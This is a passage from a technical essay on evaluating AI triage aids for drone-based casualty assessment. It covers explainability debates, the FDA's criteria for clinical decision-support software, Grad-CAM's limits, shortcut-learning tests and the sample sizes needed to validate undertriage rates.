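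The Carnegie Mellon system could already fill in part of the card. Its detectors time-stamp every prediction, so the age of a finding is available. Confidence is harder to show because the detectors don't report it, but their record in the field is a rough substitute. With the Bayesian network, Rusiecki and colleagues report correct answers on respiratory distress for 16 of 19 casualties, but on the eyes for only eight of 19. The network inferred most of the answers for both signs, because the detectors had supplied just six readings of respiratory distress and one of the eyes. Besides seeing that a finding was inferred, a medic therefore needs to know that the software is much worse at inferring some signs than others, although 19 casualties are too few to give a reliable accuracy figure for either sign.

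### Models that people can read

The second card doesn't show how the model works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that designers should instead use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Designers often attach a second, simpler model to explain a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow. If the explanation matched the black box in every case, the simpler model could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Rudin also argues that readable models often predict just as well as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful measurements.

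This is convincing for the last step of a triage aid, because SALT's four questions are already a model that people can read. Once the aid has answered them, a medic can follow the path from the answers to the triage colour in seconds. A designer who wanted to use a neural network for this step would have to show that it sorted casualties considerably better.

The argument is weaker at the start of the process, where the input is raw video, because nobody can write a short rule for recognising blood through smoke. Rudin has helped develop image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. These models are more transparent than a plain neural network, but the medic would still have to judge whether the resemblance was meaningful.

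Reading a rule is also not enough to check its result. A medic may follow every step from "breathing normal" to "yellow" even when the recorded breathing rate is wrong. Fok cites two studies in which readable models did not lead to significantly better decisions than after-the-fact explanations.

### Validated accuracy instead of explanation

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends black-box AI by comparing it with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Theories about why treatments work have often turned out to be false, so a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for a careful test of results. On this view, a triage aid must be shown to sort casualties accurately in the setting where responders will use it, but it needn't give reasons for its advice.

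*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of single cases can also do harm. A heat map on a chest X-ray marks an area of the lung but doesn't show which feature of that area mattered. Doctors tend to assume that the model relied on whatever they would have looked for. The paper recommends focusing on thorough validation and leaving explanation methods mainly to developers and auditors.

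How far a responder should follow the aid's advice depends on how accurate the aid is. Fok describes software that is right 99.999% of the time advising a person who is right 60% of the time. When unsure, that person should follow the advice, and a richer display would add almost nothing. Remote triage aids are far less accurate. In the Carnegie Mellon field runs, 44% of the answers about individual signs were wrong.

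The comparison with drugs also depends on a kind of trial that remote triage lacks. Researchers test aspirin on people in pain, but ATRACT's developers tested their system on healthy cadets acting out injuries. Even a good trial gives only an average result across the scenes it included. If smoke in the market puts one casualty outside the tested conditions, the medic can respond only if the display shows that the smoke hid the casualty's face.

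The second casualty card does this without explaining the model. It reports the evidence about the man, so the objection to heat maps doesn't apply to it. But Fok notes that the mere presence of an explanation can raise people's trust, and in one study it did so regardless of the explanation's quality. A detailed card on top of a poor detector could therefore be worse than a plain icon, and the card is no substitute for validating the detector.

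### Reasons that someone can demand afterwards

If the medic had accepted the aid's yellow rating and the man had died waiting, his family would want to know whether the camera missed the wound, the software drew a false conclusion, or the medic overlooked a warning. Knowing that the aid is right nine times out of ten would not tell them which of these happened.

In *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, Lee, Kenning and colleagues therefore ask ATRACT's developers to make every recommendation traceable to the data and the model or rule that produced it. Outside auditors should be able to examine the system, and medics must be able to override it. In the checklist, an appeal means that the responder repeats the triage and updates the casualty's status. During an incident, this is almost the only kind of appeal that could help a casualty, particularly one who is unconscious.

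Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) makes similar demands. Kitware, a US company, has an $11.5 million contract to build triage decision software for DARPA. Its system uses large language models to weigh possible courses of action, then recommends one and gives reasons that a person can challenge. These demands are a developer's advice on good practice and do not show whether medics catch more errors when they read such reasons. A language model can also write a persuasive reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

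The technical detail does not have to be on the medic's screen, because an inquiry can read it later in a log. The log must be faithful, meaning that it accurately records how the output came about. For a single decision, Fok considers faithfulness less important than checkability. A close-up of a bleeding leg helps the medic even if the network reacted to something else in the picture, but it would mislead an inquiry into why the network gave its answer.

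The ATRACT checklist makes the human operator responsible for the final legal and ethical judgement. It would be unfair to blame a medic for accepting "yellow, 88%" when the screen offered no way to question it. Developers who want the medic to carry that responsibility should therefore give the medic information to check the advice against.

### A traceable network and an explained one

The Carnegie Mellon and ATRACT systems show how much the type of model affects what a responder can check. In the Bayesian network, a medic or engineer could trace an inferred finding back through the links. Suppose the card shows "eyes probably closed" because a detector reported a head wound. If the medic sees in the picture that the "wound" is soot, they can strike it out and the software can recalculate. Using the earlier illustrative figure of a 20% chance of closed eyes in people without a head wound,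 the answer would change to "open".

Each recalculation takes less than a millisecond, and the nine signs have about 25 possible values between them. The software could therefore try every value, apply a fixed rule such as SALT's, and list the values that would change the colour. This list would supply the last line of the casualty card almost instantly. Rusiecki and colleagues haven't built such a display, but they name communicating assessments and their uncertainties to human operators as future work.

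A separate calculation produces ATRACT's saliency maps after the neural network has given its answer. For acted head injuries, Ahmad and colleagues found that the map emphasised a hand raised to the head, which they regard as a relevant cue. This may reassure a developer that the network was not relying on the grass in the background. The medic learns much less from it, because people also raise a hand to shade their eyes, and someone who is unconscious won't raise one. The map also contains no value that the medic could correct, and it doesn't show what the answer would have been without the hand.

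The Bayesian network is easier to question, but a traceable answer can still rest on a wrong number. The 70% chance of closed eyes after a head wound is only an estimate. If ten casualties have head wounds and no camera can see their eyes, the network will output "closed" for all ten unless it has other evidence. If 70% is correct, about three of these answers will be wrong. If the true figure is 40%, about six will be wrong, and the medic will see the same chain of reasoning. The trace would help someone find and replace the wrong number, but only after data from real casualties had shown that it was wrong.

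The chain may also begin with a finding that the network inferred. In the field runs, no detector had reported a head wound, so any step from a head wound to closed eyes started from a wound the network had inferred. Even when a detector does report something, the responder cannot see how the detector works.

Rusiecki and colleagues count it as a strength that the network resolves contradictions, for example when one detector finds an amputated limb and another reports normal movement. This makes the overall assessment more medically plausible, but it could also hide a useful warning, since disagreement between two detectors is a sign that one may have failed. The card should show the disagreement along with the network's answer.

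### The FDA's independent-review criterion

US law has its own version of the question whether a clinician can check the software's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency reads the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

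- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a measuring system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

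Software that fails any one of these is a device. That brings it under the FDA's oversight and does not forbid its use.

The FDA would treat a remote triage aid as a device because it analyses images, whatever its display shows. Images taken for other purposes count as medical images if the software analyses them for a medical purpose, and this includes drone video of casualties. Radar readings of breathing are very likely covered too, since the FDA includes systems that measure the body from outside. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses near-infrared camera images for bleeding in the brain.

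An aid that used no images or signals would fail the independent-review criterion instead. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It also says urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Another of the FDA's examples is stroke-triage software that uses only a radiologist's written findings and other information taken on admission. The software analyses no images, but it is a device because it advises on an urgent transfer.

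The FDA's 2022 guidance placed time-critical use under the third criterion, on recommendations. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the agency has now removed it from that criterion but still considers it under independent review. The version of 29 January replaced one issued on 6 January and only deleted leftover references to the old position. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged, and the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time critical, though its examples give some idea. Faruq and Deoras classify software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours as time critical, and triage after an explosion is far more urgent.

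Software that gives a single specific answer fails the third criterion, but under the 2026 guidance the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This does not help a drone aid that suggests one colour, since it also fails on images and urgency.

The FDA's advice on independent review is still useful to someone designing a casualty card. The output should put the information most relevant to the decision first and include what is unknown about the patient, such as missing or corrupted inputs. The labelling should describe the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. A large dataset is not enough to make independent review possible. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users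 had plenty of time. The software fails because users can't see which inputs it considered, whether the training cases resemble their own patients or which variables influenced the recommendation.

The independent-review criterion, however, is about what the software is intended to let a professional review, whereas the working test counts the wrong suggestions that responders actually reject. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. The working test also requires less of responders, who judge the evidence about one casualty while other people examine the algorithm and its validation before deployment. The FDA's doubt about urgent decisions is still a good reason to be sceptical of any card. A card has failed if medics in a realistic exercise can't find "back not seen" and act on it within 15 seconds, even if all the card's entries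 are correct.

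## What the model looks at, and how to test it

Before medics use a triage aid, its developers need to know which parts of the image its answers depend on. A network trained on footage of cadets acting injured may have learned to recognise an injured arm, the way cadets act one, or the corner of the field where they acted. Any of these could produce good scores on test footage from the same field, but only injured arms would also be present in the market.

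Developers usually begin with saliency maps, which are easy to produce but also to over-interpret. Changing the image and measuring whether the model's answer changes gives stronger evidence. Both methods test only the model, so finding out where the responder looks takes separate measurements.

### How Grad-CAM draws a map

ATRACT's maps come from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method designed for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing how strongly one visual pattern appears in each place. Later layers turn these grids into a score for each class, such as "head injury".

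Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map matters to the chosen class. For every cell in the grid, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the class score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the whole grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The average, αₖ, is the weight of feature map k. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

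M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a network has two feature maps, one for raised arms with a weight of 0.5 and one for grass with a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it appears hot. A cell with values of 0 and 5 gets −1, which is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those places probably belong to other classes. The map therefore cannot show evidence *against* a class. If steady walking lowered the score for head injury, the legs would stay blank.

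The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over the whole picture. In a drone image, one cell could cover both a hand and the hedge behind it.

Averaging the gradients causes a more serious problem. Suppose a feature map has a value of 3 in two cells, and the later layers use only the left cell, so the gradient is 2 there and 0 in the right cell. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a 3 and highlights the right cell even though the network did not use it. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes multiplying each cell by its own gradient, which gives 6 and 0.

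Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that the problem occurs in a trained network. They built one that could not use the bottom 24% of any picture but still recognised everyday objects well. Grad-CAM marked objects in that strip even though they could not have affected the answer.

The two methods agree when a network averages each feature map over the whole picture and then applies a single final layer. Draelos and Carin prove that their own method is faithful for any convolutional network with one fully connected layer at the end. ATRACT has more than one layer after its convolutions, so neither result applies to it.

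### What ATRACT's maps showed

Ahmad and colleagues published example maps for their own small network and for R(2+1)D, a larger network already trained on ground-level videos. For acted head injuries, the small network's map highlighted the raised hand, while R(2+1)D's highlighted the upper body, arm or wrist. For arm injuries, the small network responded partly to the background, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness.

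The cadets were following a script, so the raised hand may have been the main thing that distinguished "head injury" from the other five actions. The arm-injury map is more useful to the developers because it gives them a specific fault to investigate. The small network also mistook arm injury for collapse, so here a suspicious map accompanied a wrong answer. A few acted clips can't establish that medics could use odd-looking maps to decide which suggestions to discard, and much larger studies of chest X-rays suggest that they couldn't.

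### Maps from a scrambled network

A saliency map can look sensible without depending on anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a method produces much the same map after either change, it can't explain what the network learned.

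Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produce maps with crisp, attractive outlines, but these maps hardly changed when the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces contours without any learning. Ordinary Grad-CAM passed both tests.

Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, because Grad-CAM passes and can still mark a strip of the picture that the network cannot use. The result also depends on the pictures used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test with specially composed images. Developers of a drone aid should therefore run the checks on their own footage. They should also check the step that finds people, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to detectors.

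### Maps compared with experts' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from seven saliency methods with outlines drawn by radiologists for ten types of finding. A second group of radiologists provided the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often.

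The gap was widest for findings that were small, irregular or in several places, as many wounds seen from a drone are. The network could still classify well when its map was poor. It was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes, but the map's hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time. The study could not separate faults in the map from faults in the network.

Some recent results are better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the saliency map's hottest point fell on the tumour in 91% of cases, and the misses were mostly very small or faint nodules. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) found that Grad-CAM-type maps of prostate tissue agreed well with pathologists' annotations. The maps also did well in a test that removed the marked areas and measured how far the model's score fell. Saliency maps can evidently work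 for some tasks and networks, so developers have to check them for each new task and network.

How researchers choose the maps also matters. Clinicians reviewed 100 maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and found that 93 focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. But all 100 came from correct answers, so the review couldn't show whether maps for wrong answers look equally convincing.

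In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors for the saliency maps to reveal.

The maps mostly failed to expose them. The convolutional network's saliency was concentrated on the chest to almost the same degree whether the flag was right or wrong. The researchers' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map points to the chest either way. The averaging problem can't be the cause, because Grad-CAM is exact for networks with this structure.

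The network's confidence was a better guide than its maps to which flags were wrong, though still a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by map was slightly worse than keeping every flag. An error detector tuned at that hospital also performed worse in Hanoi when it used both maps and confidence than when it used confidence alone.

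A triage aid therefore shouldn't present a neat map as a sign that its advice about a particular casualty is right. Developers can still use maps from many clips to look for faults in the network, provided they confirm any suspected fault by other means.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not reliably linked to the condition. The best-known medical examples come from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems to study how well pneumonia classifiers transferred between them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on markers in the images. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia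 differed between hospitals. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a similar 2021 result, in which COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how each hospital took its images.

A model can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut for detecting a condition. Doctors often fit a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies an extreme version, in which every collapsed lung in the training data has a drain. Drone footage could create the same problem. If developers trained an aid on recordings made after crews had arrived, it might learn that a tourniquet or a kneeling medic means a severe injury. The aid would then miss the people it was meant to find, because nobody has reached them yet.

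In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the lungs in chest X-rays with a rectangle and trained networks on the rest of the image to measure how well they performed without the relevant part. They used AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was at least 0.85. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72, so the covered images contained useful information beyond these facts. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs found only two of the 35 conditions present.

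The same researchers found a shortcut that a saliency map would probably miss. In photographs of the eye, maps marked the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma. But further tests suggested that the network might be responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own. Similarly, a map for ATRACT could mark a sensible place, the raised hand, while the network uses the wrong feature.

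Recent work offers better ways to search for shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that a network may use different shortcuts in different images, which an overall summary can hide. Its method groups maps by recurring spatial patterns, then intervenes on the suspect regions inside the trained network to see whether performance changes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists image resolution among the possible shortcuts. If a drone flew lower over "injured" cadets than over running ones, a model could separate the two groups by sharpness alone.

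### Stronger tests for drone footage

**The casualty's outline.** The simplest improvement on judging maps by eye is to measure how much of the saliency falls on the casualty. A tester draws an outline around the person and applies the formula that Chapagai and colleagues used for the chest:

concentration = share of saliency inside the outline ÷ share of the picture inside the outline

A value of 1 means the saliency is no more concentrated on the casualty than on the background. The division matters because a casualty who fills 60% of the picture would receive 60% of the saliency by chance. Outlining the wound as well makes the test stricter.

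**Covering parts of the picture.** The outline test still relies on the map, but the tester can test the network directly by covering the wound, then the background, and recording how far the score falls each time. The tester also covers a patch of the same size elsewhere on the body for comparison, because any cover may affect the network's score.

The way a test hides parts of an image can decide its result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) progressively removed the areas that saliency maps had marked in breast scans and averaged the network's remaining confidence, with lower scores meaning a better map. With black patches over the removed areas, the best method scored 0.346, barely better than random removal at 0.355. With the patches excluded from the network's calculations, the best method scored 0.336 and random removal 0.512. Black patches probably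 looked so unlike a real scan that they disrupted the network's output wherever they were placed.

That cleaner technique works only for transformers, a different type of network from ATRACT's. For a convolutional network, testers can try several covers, such as blur, a plain average colour and copied nearby grass, and report whether the results agree.

A cover's shape can also give away the answer. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the cut-out around the optic disc for only one group of eyes, a network could separate healthy eyes from diseased ones perfectly. A cover that exactly follows a wound would leave the wound's shape visible. Rectangles are safer, and testers should put the same rectangles on images of uninjured people.

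If a new network trained on footage with the people covered can still tell injuries apart, the background contains clues to the labels, and the developers need to film again. This result does not prove that the original network uses those clues. Developers can check whether it does by covering parts of the test footage.

**Swapping the background.** The tester cuts a person out of one video and pastes them into another. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) describes this and similar methods for everyday actions. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) uses clips such as a person eating ice cream on a basketball court, and counts how often the model's answer matches the person and how often it matches the background. For ATRACT, a tester could paste a limping cadet into a clip of cadets running.

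Editing software can remove the blood or the gesture from footage, but filming matched pairs is more convincing. In one pair, the same actor lies in the same place with and without fake blood. In another, an actor plays someone with a head injury without raising a hand, and an uninjured person raises one to shade their eyes. If the network's answer changes with the blood or the raised hand in every pair, it has learned the props and the script. A further pair could use spilled paint or red clothing in place of blood.

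Testers need to repeat these tests for each class, flying height and lighting condition. ATRACT's background problem appeared in arm injuries, and an average over six actions could easily have hidden it. Height changes how many pixels a wound occupies, and low sun casts long shadows that may fall outside the casualty's outline.

### One clip, worked through

In an example with invented figures, a clip shows a cadet acting out an arm injury, and the network gives "arm injury" a score of 0.80. The cadet's outline covers 40% of the picture and contains 60% of the saliency, so the concentration is 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. The highest possible value, with all the saliency inside the outline, is 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5. The map looks reasonable, so the tester next changes the clip.

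| Change to the clip | Score for "arm injury" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Injured arm covered | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Equal patch of leg covered | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Background covered | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Background from another arm-injury clip | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Background from a running clip | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Covering the arm lowers the score by 0.06, but covering the leg lowers it by 0.04, so only about 0.02 is due to the arm itself. Covering the background has a far larger effect. That alone is weak evidence that the model relies on the background, because the cover hides 60% of the picture and might confuse any network.

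The swaps are more informative. The score hardly changes when the background comes from another arm-injury clip, so cutting and pasting did little damage, but it drops to 0.30 when the background comes from a running clip. The network is relying mainly on the scene, even though most of the saliency was on the cadet.

The result from one clip could be due to chance. Suppose the tester swaps backgrounds in 50 clips, and the network's answer matches the person in 28 (56%), the background in 17 (34%) and neither in five. A network that did not use the background would match it only through ordinary mistakes.

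The generated "bleeding" readings from ATRACT's chest strap might keep the arm-injury score high however the picture is altered. The tester should run the clips through the video-only version, which Ahmad and colleagues have already built, and then through the full system. If the full system's score barely changes when the whole person is covered, the score is coming from the strap readings.

### What the test report should contain

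A report on these tests should be specific enough for another team to repeat them. Before deployment, it should give:

- the version of the network, the saliency method and the layer used, and the results of the random-weight and shuffled-label checks
- how the testers chose the clips, with wrong answers included, and how many there were for each class, height and type of light
- the concentration on the casualty and on the wound, as a range as well as an average
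- the fall in score for each cover, next to the fall for an equal patch elsewhere, and the fill used
- how often answers followed the person and how often the background after a swap
- the results of the paired recordings, with and without blood or gestures
- the pass marks, fixed before testing, and every condition in which the network missed them.

The developers should decide how to handle the missed conditions. If the network relies on the background whenever the drone is above a certain height, they must either retrain it or exclude those heights from the operating conditions. If they retrain it, they must repeat the tests, because a network that can no longer use one shortcut may learn another.

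Medical experts also need to judge what counts as a shortcut, because the tests measure only how much the network depends on the background, not whether it should. For example, the software treats a collapsed stall on top of someone as background, but a medic would reasonably take it into account.

An aid could pass every test and still be inaccurate. A network may rely entirely on the casualty's arm and mistake mud for blood, or recognise a wound correctly and misjudge its severity. Restricting a network to the relevant area doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from another source, the one trained only on lungs scored 0.53 for fluid around the lungs, close to guessing, while the one trained on whole images scored 0.72, although it had access to every shortcut.

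The tests can also miss errors that have nothing to do with location. At Stanford, the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues tested still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above those without it. But with the training hospital's cut-off for raising a flag, the share of cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Covering or swapping parts of the images would not have revealed this drop, which the researchers found by comparing the network's answers with diagnoses that radiologists had agreed on.

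## Which errors the aid makes, and how many cases are needed to know

The most direct evidence about a triage aid is a count of its right and wrong answers. ATRACT recognises its six acted behaviours with 85.7% accuracy. Before relying on that figure, a medic needs to know which answers were wrong, how much harm those mistakes would do, and how many recordings the figure comes from.

### Two networks with the same score

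Ahmad and colleagues reached 85.7% with two video networks, their own small one and the larger R(2+1)D. Both always recognised limping, collapsing, running and crawling. The small network also recognised head injury but mistook arm injury for collapse. R(2+1)D recognised arm injury but mistook head injury for arm injury.

The researchers don't specify which actions count as low, mild or severe injury. If collapse and head injury are severe and arm injury is mild, the small network's mistake would be overtriage, because it would send a medic to someone with a hurt arm. R(2+1)D's mistake would be undertriage, because someone with a head injury would have to wait. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would think the two networks equally safe.

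### How many clips make 85.7%

The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the test set, but the published accuracies suggest that it is seven. Of the 23 accuracies in the two results tables, 22 are sevenths. An accuracy of 85.7% is six sevenths, and 71.4%, 57.1%, 42.9% and 28.6% are five, four, three and two sevenths. The exception is 25.6%, for heart rate alone.

This pattern suggests a test set of seven clips, or a small multiple of seven. With 14 clips, about half of the possible scores would fall between sevenths, so 22 scores landing on exact sevenths would be a strange coincidence. The confusions also fit a set of seven. If one clip showed an arm injury and one a head injury, each network made exactly one mistake. The 25.6% may be a misprint for 28.6%, since a test set divisible by seven would need at least 133 clips to produce it. All this is inferred from arithmetic, so a buyer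 should check it against the paper's supplement or ask the developers.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval works fairly well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of clips, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For six correct out of seven, this comes to (1.132 ± 0.377) ÷ 1.549, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. With 12 correct out of 14, the range would still be 60% to 96%.

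With seven clips, several of the paper's comparisons depend on a single clip. The generated vital signs raised the small network's accuracy from 71.4% to 85.7%, which is one more correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that posture is the most informative reading from the chest strap because it reached 57.1% alone while breathing rate reached 42.9%, which is also a difference of one clip. The four behaviours that both networks "always" recognised would have had one or two clips each, and one success in one attempt gives an interval of 21% to 100% for the recognition rate.

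### The 5% target and the 59 casualties

The best-known limits for triage errors come from ordinary trauma care in the United States. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives limits of at most 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage. Undertriage here is the share of seriously injured patients whom ambulance crews take to a hospital without a trauma centre. Overtriage is the share of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom they take to a trauma centre unnecessarily.

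Real services miss these aims. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found undertriage of 14% to 34%, and half of seriously injured older adults in the US are treated outside trauma centres. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives the Dutch limit for undertriage as 10% and states that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets either country's limit with acceptable overtriage.

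The guideline is explicitly not meant for mass casualty events, and *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* treats using its two limits in such events as debatable. The overtriage limit is harder to defend. If ten of the forty people in the market are severely injured, 35% overtriage among the other thirty adds ten or eleven people to the urgent queue, roughly doubling it. Two medics could not handle the extra patients the way a city's hospitals can. The 5% undertriage limit is still a reasonable starting point, because missing a severe injury is at least as dangerous in the market as on an ordinary day.

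To show that an aid meets the 5% limit, developers must test it on many severe casualties. If the aid's true undertriage rate is exactly 5%, the chance that it misses none of n severe casualties is 0.95ⁿ. With 20 casualties, that chance is 36%, so a perfect result would be weak evidence that the aid meets the limit. With 59, it falls to 4.8%. A test therefore needs at least 59 severe casualties, with no misses, to support undertriage below 5% with 95% confidence. If the aid misses one casualty, the test needs 93, and if it misses four, 181.

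The smallest test, which requires no misses in 59 severe casualties, is also risky for the developer. An aid with a true undertriage rate of 2% would pass it only 30% of the time. The same aid would pass a test with 181 severe casualties and up to four misses allowed about 70% of the time.

Lightly injured people do not count towards the 59. If one casualty in ten is severe, a realistic exercise would need about 590 casualties to include enough severe ones. Repeated clips of the same actors count for less than they seem to, because a network that misreads one actor's limp will probably misread it again. Testers can estimate the effective number of cases as:

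effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

n is the number of clips, m is the number of clips per actor, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same actor, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, ten clips of each of six actors give about as much information as 16 independent cases.

The published field tests are far smaller than this. Rusiecki and colleagues report two runs of the Carnegie Mellon system, with 11 and 9 casualties. Even if all 20 casualties had been severe and the system had made no mistakes, the result would have supported only a claim of an undertriage rate below about 14%.

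### Putting a cost on each error

A confusion matrix counts each type of error, and each type can then be weighted by the harm it does. *Accuracy of Triage Systems for Mass Casualty Incidents in Live Simulations* (2023), a systematic review, lists 57 errors that responders made with START in exercises published in 2010. START's black tag covers both the dead and people whom responders do not expect to survive, so a living casualty wrongly given one may get no treatment.

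The error weights in this table are illustrative. Calling a green casualty yellow has a weight of 1, and wrongly giving someone a black tag has a weight of 100. Each cell shows the number of errors multiplied by the weight of that error.

| True category | Tagged red | Tagged yellow | Tagged green | Tagged black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 9 × 10 = 90 | 7 × 20 = 140 | 1 × 100 = 100 |
| Yellow | 8 × 2 = 16 | | 16 × 3 = 48 | 0 |
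| Green | 6 × 2 = 12 | 9 × 1 = 9 | | 1 × 100 = 100 |

Weighted by harm, the errors total 515. The two wrong black tags are under 4% of the errors but 39% of the weighted total. The most common mistake, tagging yellow casualties green, makes up 28% of the errors and 9% of the weighted total. To reduce harm rather than raise accuracy, a developer would start with the wrong black tags and the red casualties whom responders tagged green, not the boundary between yellow and green.

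The result depends on the weights. If a wrong black tag had a weight of 20 instead of 100, those two errors would make up only 11% of the total. A needless red tag also does more harm when there are fewer medics. Doctors and responders should therefore agree on the weights before anyone sees the results, and a buyer comparing two aids should check whether the same aid does better under several plausible sets of weights. The DARPA competition also weights its findings, giving Rusiecki and colleagues up to four points for severe bleeding but at most two for head trauma.

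A drone could realistically mark a living person as dead. Recent UK inquests raised the concern that existing triage tools often declare people dead when they are not breathing, with little time to consider whether treatment might work. A drone cannot open an airway to find out. The simplest safeguard is to prevent the aid from suggesting black. It would instead report "no breathing movement seen" and request a responder, much like the violet code in the drone procedure that Álvarez-García and colleagues presented to their experts. Medics would then visit some people who had already died, which takes time but is much less harmful than leaving someone who could have lived.

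### How well people sort casualties unaided

An aid that makes mistakes may still do better than people working without it, so its error rates need to be compared with theirs. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest human figures. It combined studies of START, most of them exercises with simulated casualties. Responders chose the right colour for 73% of casualties (95% interval 67% to 78%), but single studies ranged from 27% to 99%. Accuracy was 87% for green, 85% for black, 80% for red and 66% for yellow.

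Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026) field-tested the UK's newer tool in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, sending teams of police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff through a staged attack with 37 casualties (33 actors and four manikins). The teams made 259 assessments over seven runs, taking about ten seconds per casualty. Ambulance staff using the Major Incident Triage Tool took about 31 seconds and were right about as often (79.3%).

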